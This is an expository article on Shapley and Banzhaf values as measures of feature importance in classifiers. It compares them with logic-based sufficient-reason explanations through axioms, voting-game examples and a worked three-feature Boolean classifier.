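# Shapley and Banzhaf values as measures of feature importance in classifiers, and their relation to logic-based explanations

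## Two ways to explain a classifier's decision

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes. It might sort loan applications into granted and refused, or scans into healthy and suspicious. Shapley values and Banzhaf values are two formulas from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how to share the credit. Since about 2010, machine learning researchers have used the Shapley value, and less often the Banzhaf value, to score how much each piece of information about a case contributed to its class. Since 2018, other researchers have used logic to explain the same decisions, by looking for small sets of facts about the case that guarantee its class whatever the other facts are. The two kinds of explanation can disagree about which facts mattered, and much of the recent literature is about when they disagree and whether better scores would agree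 with the logic-based explanations.

### Features, instances and classifiers

A classifier's inputs are called features, and each feature has a set of possible values, such as yes and no, or a range of incomes. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a model as a list of features, their possible values, and a function that turns every combination of values into one output. An instance is one such combination together with its output. The definition also requires that the function is not constant, since a classifier that gives everybody the same answer leaves nothing to explain.

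Treating the classifier as a function means ignoring how it works inside. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, illustrate this with a small model that detects pregnancy from three tests. The model calculates a probability and answers "yes" if it passes a threshold, say 90%. Its decision function can be written as a table with eight rows, one for each combination of test results, and a yes or no in each row. A neural network or a handwritten list of rules with the same eight answers would have the same decision function.

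All the explanations discussed here are local. Each concerns one instance and the class predicted for it, and may be quite different for another applicant or patient.

### How much did it count, and what settled it?

Suppose a bank's classifier refuses a loan to a woman with a low income, a missed payment last year and ten years in the same job. She might want to know how much each of these counted. The answer would be a list of numbers, perhaps 0.5 towards refusal for the missed payment, 0.3 towards it for the low income, and 0.1 against it for the steady job. An explanation of this kind is called a feature attribution.

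She might also want to know which of these facts were enough to determine the decision. The answer could be the missed payment and the low income, because the classifier refuses every applicant who has both, however long they have held their job. Picking out the features that explain one decision is called feature selection. The term also has an older meaning in machine learning, choosing a model's inputs before training, but it is not used that way here. Létoffé and colleagues describe selection as an answer to a "Why?" question and attribution as a measure of relative importance.

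*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens by attributing a model's prediction for one Titanic passenger to her features. The model puts her chance of survival at 67%, against 32% for passengers in general. Being female accounts for the whole increase. Travelling third class lowers the estimate, and being an adult lowers it slightly.

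Shih and colleagues illustrate selection with a model of university admissions that has four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first application, a pass in the entrance exam, and good enough grades. The model admits anyone whose computed probability is at least 0.50. A student with all four features has a probability of 0.9971, but work experience and good enough grades are sufficient by themselves. In the paper's table of all sixteen possible applicants, four have both, and the lowest probability among them is 0.9057, for someone who has applied before and failed the exam.

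Each kind of answer provides something the other lacks. The woman at the bank learns from the selected pair that her ten years in one job could not have saved the application, but she does not learn which of the two facts weighed more. The scores rank the two facts, but it is much less clear what a score of 0.3 guarantees, if anything.

### A running example

A classifier with three binary features is small enough to work through by hand, and it already shows most of the difficulties. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use this one:

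f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₂ if x₁ = 1, and x₃ if x₁ = 0.

In logical notation, the classifier is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The class equals x₂ when x₁ is true and x₃ when x₁ is false.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Class | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | instance B |
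| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | instance A |

Instance B is (1,0,1) and has class 0. The values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 are enough to determine that class, because the only rows that share them, (1,0,0) and (1,0,1), both have class 0. Neither value is enough alone: (1,1,0) has x₁ = 1 but class 1, and (0,0,1) has x₂ = 0 but class 1. Combining either value with x₃ = 1 is not enough either, since (1,1,1) agrees with B on x₁ and x₃, and (0,0,1) agrees with B on x₂ and x₃, yet both have class 1. Logicians call a set of values a sufficient reason if it determines the class but would no longer do so if any value were removed. The only sufficient reason for B's class is x₁ = 1 together with x₂ = 0.

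Instance A, which is (1,1,1) with class 1, has two sufficient reasons. One is again x₁ and x₂. The other is x₂ and x₃, because if both are 1, the class is 1 whichever of them the switch selects. Every feature occurs in at least one sufficient reason for A, whereas x₃ occurs in none for B.

Someone who thinks in terms of scores may still hesitate to dismiss x₃ in B. Four of the eight rows in the table have class 1, but among the four rows with x₃ = 1, three do. For a person who knew nothing else about the instance, learning that x₃ = 1 would therefore be evidence for class 1 and against B's actual class. The dispute between the two approaches is about whether an explanation should count evidence like this.

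### Easy and hard problems

Checking B meant looking at eight rows. With n binary features the table has 2ⁿ rows, which is more than a million for 20 features and more than a billion for 30. Real classifiers come in a shorter form, as a formula, a decision tree or a network. The practical question is whether an algorithm can find the explanation from that form without writing out the table. Computer scientists sort such problems into complexity classes.

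P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of 0s and 1s for the variables of a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" makes the formula true. The choice (1,1,1) proves that the formula of the running example is satisfiable, and checking it is quick. When a formula has thousands of variables, finding such a choice may take far longer than checking one.

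For problems in coNP, a "no" answer has a short proof. An example is checking whether a formula is true under every choice of values, since a single choice that makes it false proves that the answer is "no". Checking whether some features settle a class is the same kind of problem. For instance, the row (1,1,1) is enough to refute the claim that x₁ and x₃ settle the class of B.

#P (read "sharp P") is a class of counting problems. Here the task is to say how many choices of values make the formula true, which for the running example is four. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count also reveals whether there are any solutions at all. It matters for attribution because an average over the rows of a table is a count in disguise: the average class in the running example is four divided by eight.

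A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. #P-hard and #P-complete are the corresponding terms for counting problems. An NP-hardness result means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the problem unless P = NP. P ≠ NP is still a conjecture, but Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026.

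Hardness also depends on how the classifier is represented. Shih and colleagues convert their models into ordered decision diagrams, a kind of flowchart that tests the features in a fixed order. Counting the instances that a diagram classifies as "yes" takes time proportional to the diagram's size. But they show that the conversion is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, a very simple type of probabilistic model.

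### Features as players

Scores from game theory require a cooperative game, which consists of a set of players and a characteristic function that gives every set of players a number representing what they achieve together. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, follow the usual convention that the empty set is worth 0. In a voting game, a set is worth 1 if its members can carry a motion and 0 if they cannot, and adding members never turns a winning set into a losing one. In a weighted voting game, a common special case, the voters hold different numbers of votes and a set wins by reaching a quota. Computing the Shapley value is #P-complete even for weighted voting games, as Létoffé and colleagues note.

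In explanations, the players are the features of one instance. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the expression "1 OR 1" to show why it is worth considering every set of features. Some earlier methods hid one value at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. If either 1 is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so those methods give both values a contribution of zero and leave the result unexplained.

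Their own method compares the prediction from each set of known values with the prediction from none. With both values hidden, the result is 1 in three cases out of four. With either or both known, it is certain to be 1. So each value alone is worth 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and the two together are also worth 1/4. If the values are revealed one at a time, the first adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing, so each adds 1/8 on average over the two possible orders. These averages are the Shapley values of this game, and they sum to the 1/4 to be explained. Under selection, the same expression has two sufficient reasons with one member each, because either 1 alone settles the result.

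The definition of a game leaves open what the worth of a set of features measures. It could be an average prediction, as in "1 OR 1", or it could be 1 when the set determines the class and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues stress that each characteristic function has its own Shapley values. They attribute the misleading scores they find in current practice to the characteristic function, not to Shapley's formula.

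### Where the two approaches come from

Shapley and Banzhaf values began in economics and politics. Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, and *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) calls it a central solution concept of cooperative game theory. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) applied it to voting bodies, including the United States Congress. In 1965, the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed instead counting the voting combinations in which a voter could change the outcome. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) applied this measure to the Electoral College and found that a voter in New York had 3.312 times the power of a voter elsewhere in the country. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) points out that the British scientist Lionel Penrose had published essentially the same measure in 1946, but hardly anyone had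 noticed. It also insists that Penrose and Banzhaf meant to measure a voter's influence on the outcome, while Shapley and Shubik meant to measure a voter's expected share of a prize. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single classifications in 2010. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then unified six existing explanation methods in a framework called SHAP. It described exact computation as "challenging" and offered ways to approximate it, and its accompanying software is now the best-known tool for feature attribution.

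The logical approach to explaining classifiers is newer, although it draws on old ideas. Shih and colleagues introduced prime-implicant explanations in 2018 for Bayesian network classifiers, borrowing the term from the study of Boolean formulas. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva extended the idea to any model that can be written as constraints for an automated solver, and tried it on neural networks, in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018; published at a conference in 2019). In logic, abduction means reasoning back from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it; here the observation is the predicted class, and the hypotheses are the feature values. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact Shapley values and sufficient reasons for the same small Boolean functions, and concluded that the Shapley values can misrepresent which features matter.

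## The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are both averages of a player's marginal contributions. Let N be a set of n players, and let the characteristic function v give the worth v(S) of each set S of players. The marginal contribution of player i to a set S that does not contain i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It can be negative, and it usually depends on which players are already in S. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets that i can join, and the two values weight them differently.

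The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S without i, and s is the number of players in S. The Banzhaf value of player i is

βᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

with the sum over the same sets.

### Joining orders and coin tosses

Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, and all n! orders are equally likely. The weight in Shapley's formula is the probability that i finds exactly the members of S in the room, because those s players can enter before i in s! orders and the other n − s − 1 can enter after i in (n − s − 1)! orders. The Shapley value is therefore i's expected marginal contribution on entering.

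The Banzhaf value of player i is i's expected marginal contribution to a random set of the other players, where a separate fair coin toss decides whether each of them is present. All 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets are therefore equally likely.

Napel (2017) points out in *Voting Power* that, with five players, the Shapley weight is 1/5 for the empty set and for the set of all four others, but 1/30 for a set of two. The Banzhaf weight is 1/16 for every set. The random order behind the Shapley value makes all sizes of S equally likely, whereas the coin tosses behind the Banzhaf value mostly produce sets of about half the players. With 21 players, i's contribution to the empty set has a weight of 1/21 in the Shapley value and less than one in a million in the Banzhaf value.

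Both values are semivalues. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, describe each semivalue by a probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The semivalue is player i's expected marginal contribution when a number p is drawn from this distribution and every other player is present with probability p. A uniform p gives the Shapley value, and a p fixed at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value. Neither value generalises the other. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, called Banzhaf's index "comparable—but not actually equivalent" to the Shapley-Shubik index, which is the Shapley value of a voting game.

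Some people think the joining order is out of place when the players are features. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, ask why the feature vector (man, 40) should differ from (40, man). Banzhaf raised a similar objection about voters in 1965, and Felsenthal and Machover think his objection rests on a misunderstanding. They seem to be right, at least about the mathematics, because drawing a uniform p produces the same weights without an order. The choice to give all sizes of S the same total weight does need a defence.

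### Four axioms

Game theorists usually justify a value by listing properties that it alone has. The standard list for the Shapley value has four.

- Symmetry: if i and j make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither of them, their scores are equal.
- Null player: if all of i's marginal contributions are 0, i's score is 0.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's score in it is the sum of that player's scores in the two.
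- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

Shapley proved in 1953 that only his value satisfies all four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity. The Banzhaf value satisfies the last three, so by Shapley's theorem it cannot also satisfy efficiency. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) makes the same point about its own Banzhaf-based score.

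### Splitting a game into joint effects

Shapley's proof also shows exactly where the two values differ. The unanimity game of a non-empty set T of players gives a set the worth 1 if it contains all of T, and 0 otherwise. This worth is a pure joint effect, because no proper subset of T achieves any of it alone.

Every game with v(∅) = 0 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of unanimity games. The weight a(T) is v(T) minus the weights of all smaller non-empty subsets of T, so it measures what T adds beyond their effects. For a single player, a({i}) = v({i}), and for a pair, a({i,j}) = v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}). Game theorists call these weights Harsanyi dividends. In the "1 OR 1" game, each feature value has a weight of 1/4, and the pair has a weight of −1/4 because the two values duplicate each other.

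*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the key step for a unanimity game. Players outside T are null players and receive 0. Members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they receive equal scores. By efficiency these scores add up to 1, so each must be 1/|T|. Multiplying the game by a(T) multiplies the scores by a(T), and additivity then fixes the scores in every other game.

The Banzhaf share follows from the coin flips. A member of T contributes 1 if all the other |T| − 1 members are present, which has probability (1/2)^(|T| − 1), and contributes nothing otherwise. Casajus and Takeng (2024), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, write both values in this form, with a player's score equal to the sum of the player's shares in all the joint effects that involve that player.

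| Players in the joint effect | Shapley share of each | Banzhaf share of each | Sum of the Banzhaf shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | about 0.02 |

If no joint effect involves more than two players, the two values are the same. In "1 OR 1", both values are 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. For joint effects of three or more players, Banzhaf shares shrink much faster than Shapley shares as the number of players grows, which can change the ranking.

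The Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank players differently. In one four-player game, a set is worth 0.3 if it contains player 1, plus another 1 if it contains all of players 2, 3 and 4. The Shapley values are 0.3 for player 1 and 1/3 for each of the others, which add up to 1.3, the worth of the full set. The Banzhaf value is still 0.3 for player 1 but only 1/4 for each of the others, which moves player 1 from last place to first.

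Such reversals may be uncommon in practice. Karczmarz and colleagues compared the two values on ensembles of decision trees trained on four datasets. On three of the datasets, the 20 features with the largest average scores (ignoring signs) came in the same order under both values. The two rankings usually differed by about one swap among the first ten features. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) also describes the rankings as often similar. However, these findings cover only tree models and one type of characteristic function, and averaging over many instances can hide a reversal in a single decision.

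### What replaces efficiency

Uniquely characterizing the Banzhaf value requires replacing the efficiency axiom with another. Dubey and Shapley used an axiom that sets the sum of the players' values in each voting game to the Banzhaf total. In *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988), Lehrer kept the other standard axioms but replaced the condition on the total with one on merging players.

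Suppose players i and j always act together and so count as one player. The merging condition, called 2-efficiency, requires the merged player's score to equal the sum of i's and j's scores in the original game. Casajus and Takeng cite a characterisation of the Banzhaf value as the only value that satisfies both 2-efficiency and the dummy player property. The dummy player property requires that a player who adds the same amount to every set has that amount as its score.

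For the joint effect of players 2, 3 and 4, players 2 and 3 each have a Banzhaf value of 1/4. If they merge, the merged player and player 4 are both needed, and the merged player's Banzhaf value is 1/2, the sum of the two original values. Players 2 and 3 each have a Shapley value of 1/3, but the merged player's is 1/2, so merging lowers their total Shapley value by 1/6.

This matters for features because a data table can often store the same information in one column or two. A date might be a single feature, or a day and a month. Under Banzhaf, the two columns' scores add up to the score of the combined column, but merging them can change the scores of other features. In the example, player 4's score rises to 1/2 under either value when players 2 and 3 merge.

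### Do the axioms suit features?

Symmetry is the least controversial requirement, but there are reasons to drop it. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) mentions a method that gives some joining orders a higher probability than others, based on what is known about causes. For instance, if education comes before income, one might want education to join first.

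*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes a different point about equal shares, using a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is 0, so the whole prediction f(x) is a joint effect of all d features. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of f(x)/d, whether its value is 100 or 0.1. The Banzhaf values are also equal, but smaller. The equal split is defensible because the expected output is 0 whichever feature is missing, but it will mislead anyone who expects a feature's score to reflect the size of its value.

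The null player axiom seems hard to reject, but whether a feature that the model does not use is a null player depends on the characteristic function. The converse of the axiom is false, so a score of 0 does not prove that a feature had no effect. Naudot and colleagues give a game with three players in which the empty set and the full set are worth 0 and every other set is worth 1. Each player adds 1 when it joins the empty set and subtracts 1 when it joins the other two. These contributions cancel, so all the Banzhaf values are 0. The Shapley values are also 0, because they must be equal and add up to 0.

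Additivity simplifies computation. The output of a tree ensemble is the average of its trees' outputs, so a program can score the features one tree at a time. Additivity also excludes some strange attribution rules. The 2020 critique describes a rule that gives each dummy player its constant contribution and divides the remainder equally among the other players. Suppose player 1 contributes 10 alone, and players 1 and 2 have a joint effect of 0.1. Neither is a dummy player, so this rule gives them 5.05 each. Their Shapley values are 10.05 and 0.05.

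Li and colleagues argue against additivity. They judge a ranking by adding the players in ranked order and summing the worths of the sets along the way, so a good ranking puts helpful players first. A random search immediately found two four-player games where the Shapley ranking is the best possible in each game but the worst possible in their sum. The example proves that adding scores can produce a very poor ranking, but it does not show how often this happens with real models.

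Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is also the only value that satisfies symmetry, efficiency and marginality, which requires a player's score to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Casajus and Takeng describe this characterisation. It does not involve sums of games, so a critic of the Shapley value who rejects additivity would also have to reject one of Young's conditions.

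Efficiency is the most disputed of the four. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider it the property that matters, because it ties the scores to the quantity that someone wants to explain. A bank could then say that an applicant's risk is 0.4 above average and that a missed payment accounts for 0.25 of that 0.4. But efficiency alone does not single out the Shapley value. For any fixed joining order, the marginal contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), so averaging them over any probability distribution of joining orders gives efficient scores.

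*Feature Importance* (2023) asks why importance should add up when features interact. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) raises the same concern about correlated features. Felsenthal and Machover's objection is about voting, but it also applies to feature importance. In a committee of three, each member's Shapley value is 1/3 whether a motion needs all three votes or only two. But a member can change the outcome more often under the majority rule, so the Banzhaf value rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Efficient scores divide a fixed total, so they cannot all rise when everyone's influence grows.

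Scores must satisfy efficiency if they are meant to show how much of a prediction came from each feature, but not if they are only used to rank features. Li and colleagues note that researchers who only need a ranking often regard efficiency as a redundant normalisation.

Banzhaf values can be rescaled so that they add up correctly, but *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) points out that the rescaled values are no longer additive, and comparisons between games become unreliable. In an example from Felsenthal and Machover, a motion needs three votes. If only three of the four members have a vote, the first member's Banzhaf value is 1/4, which rescales to 1/3. If the fourth member also gets a vote, the first member's value rises to 3/8, but the rescaled value falls to 1/4.

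### Simple games and swing players

Voting games, in which every set either wins (1) or loses (0), are also called simple games, though that term usually also requires the full set to win. A set that wins is called a winning coalition, and it is minimal if removing any one member would make it lose. The minimal winning coalitions define the game, since a set wins exactly when it contains one of them.

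Player i is a swing player for a set S that does not contain i if S loses and S ∪ {i} wins. In a simple game with n players, every marginal contribution is 0 or 1, so the Banzhaf value of i is the number of i's swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. The Shapley value of i is the share of all orderings of the players in which i turns a losing set into a winning one by joining it.

Napel works through a vote in which A has 35 votes, B has 20, and C, D and E have 15 each, with 51 needed to win. The minimal winning coalitions are AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE. B is a swing player for five of the sixteen sets of other voters (A, AC, AD, AE and CDE), so its Banzhaf value is 5/16. The Banzhaf values are 11/16 for A and 3/16 for each of C, D and E. The Shapley values are 9/20 for A, 1/5 for B and 7/60 for each of the others.

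The two rankings agree here, and they must in every game with voting weights. More generally, Napel states that if replacing j by i never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, then i ranks at least as high as j under both values. A reversal is possible only when neither player can always replace the other. In Napel's example with eight players, a winning coalition needs at least two of players 1 to 4, together with either player 5 and at least one of players 6 to 8, or all of players 6 to 8. Player 1 has a higher Banzhaf value than player 6 (3/16 against 11/64) but a lower Shapley value (13/140 against 11/105).

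Shapley's uniqueness proof does not apply to simple games, as Felsenthal and Machover explain, because a set can have a worth of 2 in the sum of two simple games, so the sum need not be a simple game. Shapley and Shubik had cited the proof in 1954 when they wrote that any other way of assigning power would be inconsistent. Dubey repaired the argument in 1975 with the transfer axiom. It requires a player's scores in two simple games to have the same sum as the player's scores in two games built from them, one in which a set wins if it wins in either original game and one in which it wins only if it wins in both.

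### A game and its dual

The dual of a game v is the game vᵈ(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S), where N∖S is the set of players outside S. If v is a simple game, S wins in the dual exactly when the players outside S lose in v, so the winning coalitions of the dual are those that can block a motion in v. For example, if three players must all agree in v, any one of them can block, so one player is enough to win in the dual.

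Every player has the same Shapley value in a game as in its dual, and the same Banzhaf value. To prove it, take a player i and a set S without i, and let R be the set of all the players who are neither in S nor equal to i. In the dual, i's marginal contribution to S is

vᵈ(S ∪ {i}) − vᵈ(S) = v(N∖S) − v(R) = v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R),

which is i's marginal contribution to R in the original game. As S runs through all the sets without i, so does R, each exactly once. The Banzhaf value weights all of them equally, so its total is unchanged. If S has s members, R has n − s − 1, and swapping these two numbers leaves the Shapley weight s!(n − s − 1)!/n! as it was. Both values are therefore the same in the two games.

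The proof holds for all games, not only those with worths of 0 or 1, but it requires symmetric weights. If each of the other players were present with probability 0.9, a player's score would be 0.81 when all three must agree and 0.01 when one is enough. For classifiers, the result will connect the sets of features that guarantee a class with the sets whose change can alter the class.

### The best linear approximation

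The Banzhaf value can also be interpreted without axioms or voting, as a coefficient in a linear approximation of a game. The approximation is g(S) = b + the sum of xᵢ over the players in S, with a constant b and one number xᵢ for each player. The best fit minimises the sum of (v(S) − g(S))² over all 2ⁿ sets. Hammer and Holzman showed that the best xᵢ is player i's Banzhaf value, as *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) recounts.

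In a linear regression over all 2ⁿ sets, the presence of one player is independent of the presence of any other, so the best coefficient for i is the average worth of the sets with i minus the average worth of the sets without i. Pairing each set S that does not contain i with S ∪ {i} shows that this difference is the average of i's marginal contributions, with equal weights.

Shapley values solve a similar problem with a constraint. Charnes and colleagues required the linear formula to be exact for the empty set and the full set, and weighted the other sets according to their size. With four players, each set of one or three players gets twice the weight of a set of two.

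In the earlier game, player 1 adds 0.3, and players 2, 3 and 4 together add 1 only when all three are present. The Banzhaf fit is −0.25, plus 0.3 if player 1 is present, plus 0.25 for each other player present. Its squared errors over the sixteen sets add up to 1, compared with 10/3 for the Shapley fit. But the full set has value 1.3, which the Shapley fit matches exactly, while the Banzhaf fit gives 0.8. When the players are features, the full set stands for the complete instance, so the Banzhaf fit can be closer on average and still give the wrong value for the prediction being explained.

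## Turning a classifier's prediction into a game

The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas both require the worth of every set of players. A classifier does not provide these numbers, because it assigns a class only to a complete input, not to a subset of features. Anyone scoring features must therefore first decide what the model outputs when some features are unknown, and different decisions lead to different scores from the same formula. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) reviewed the methods then in use and concluded that this choice makes Shapley's uniqueness theorem meaningless.

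### What to do about unknown features

Let f be the model, x the instance, S the set of known features, and X a random input from the population. Most methods use one of three games.

- The conditional game averages the model's output over the inputs that agree with x on S: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- The interventional game keeps x's values for S and draws the other features from the whole population, whatever the values in S are: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
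- The baseline game takes the other features from one fixed input b: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest).

Suppose the only known fact about a loan applicant is a low income. In the conditional game, the worth of this fact is the model's average output for applicants with that income, who may also have missed more payments than most. In the interventional game, it is the model's average output over all applicants' records after each income is replaced with the low one. In the baseline game, it is the model's output for a single reference record with the same replacement.

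The conditional and interventional games are both versions of the average game. Their value is the model's average output when no features are known and f(x) when all of them are. If the features are statistically independent, the two versions are the same, because the known values then carry no information about the unknown ones. A feature's SHAP score is its exact Shapley value in the average game.

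If b is a random member of the population, the expected baseline scores equal the interventional scores, by additivity. Another variant draws each unknown feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the unknown features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls this the joint-marginal variant.

### A feature the model never uses

The conditional and interventional games can differ on whether a feature matters. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two binary features and the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the population, the two features are always equal, and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. For the instance (1,1), the games are as follows.

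| Known features | Conditional game | Interventional game |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the row for x₂. If we learn that x₂ = 1, we also know that x₁ = 1, so the conditional average rises to 1. If we instead set x₂ to 1 and draw x₁ at random, the average does not change. The Shapley values are 1/4 for each feature in the conditional game, but 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in the interventional game.

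So x₂ is a null player in the interventional game, but not in the conditional game, where it adds 1/2 to the empty set.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The fitted model used only three of them: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional game still gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that someone checking whether a model ignores a protected characteristic could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

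They also found that the conditional game is hard to estimate. If no other patient in the data shares any of a patient's exact values, any single value identifies the patient. Whichever feature joins first gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, so all ten features get the same Shapley value. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

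### Which game is right?

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional game on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. To find out what an input does, one should set it to a value and leave the other inputs as they were, and the interventional average describes exactly this experiment. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used the interventional average as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right quantity to compute, and that researchers who tried to get closer to the conditional expectation were making SHAP worse.

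The main objection to the interventional game is that it can evaluate the model on impossible inputs. In the example, it uses the model's output for (1,0), an input that never occurs. A second model that outputs x₂ would agree with the first on every input that does occur. The conditional game gives the two models identical scores, while the interventional game gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. Whether this distinction is useful depends on one's purpose. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that the interventional game can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features.

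*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argued that neither game is right in general. This seems correct. An auditor checking the program's use of a protected characteristic wants to know how the function uses it, while someone studying which facts about patients go together with a high predicted risk has no reason to care about patients who cannot exist.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. They prove that the two meanings coincide under certain conditions, one of which is that the other features do not already determine the feature. The two-feature example violates this condition because x₂ determines x₁, so even x₁ is conditionally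 irrelevant. A positive score in the conditional game therefore does not show that a feature adds information to the others.

Researchers have tried to find a compromise. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposed multiplying the model's output by the probability density p of the input, so that outputs for very unlikely inputs count for little. The scores then add up to f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b) rather than to the difference between two predictions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) used assumptions about how the features affect each other. For linear models with two features, its symmetric scores equal the interventional ones if a common cause makes the features correlated, and the conditional ones if each feature influences the other.

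*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the interventional game as the most common choice, and recent releases of TreeSHAP, the part of the SHAP tool for decision trees, use it by default. Analysts in the *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* study rated the joint-marginal variant the clearest, although it produces even more impossible inputs. Clarity doesn't make a game correct, but it may help explain why the simpler games are popular.

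### The average game for the running example

The running example outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the features are independent, so each instance has only one average game and the dispute about correlated features does not arise. With the classes written as 0 and 1, the worth of a set of features is the share of class 1 among the inputs that agree with the instance on that set. For an instance with x₂ = 1, the set {x₂} has worth 3/4, because three of the four inputs with x₂ = 1 have class 1.

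| Known features | Instance A: (1,1,1), class 1 | Instance B: (1,0,1), class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

In A, feature 2 adds 1/4 to the value of the empty set, 1/2 to that of feature 1, 1/4 to that of feature 3, and 1/2 to that of features 1 and 3 together. With three players, the Shapley weights of these four contributions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the Shapley value of feature 2 is 3/8. Its Banzhaf value is the unweighted average of the four contributions, which is also 3/8.

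The same calculation for the other features gives the scores (0, 3/8, 1/8) for A and (−1/4, −3/8, 1/8) for B. They add up to 1/2 for A and −1/2 for B, the differences between the actual classes and the average of 1/2. A negative score means that the feature moves the prediction towards class 0, so in B features 1 and 2 move it towards the actual class and feature 3 moves it away. In A, feature 1 has a score of 0 because it adds 1/4 when it joins feature 2 and subtracts 1/4 when it joins feature 3. We discuss later whether this score is a defect.

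The Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal for every feature in this game. They can differ only through joint effects of three or more players, and this game has none because no product in the classifier's polynomial, x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₃, contains more than two features. Averaging over an unknown feature replaces it with 1/2, so it cannot create a longer product.

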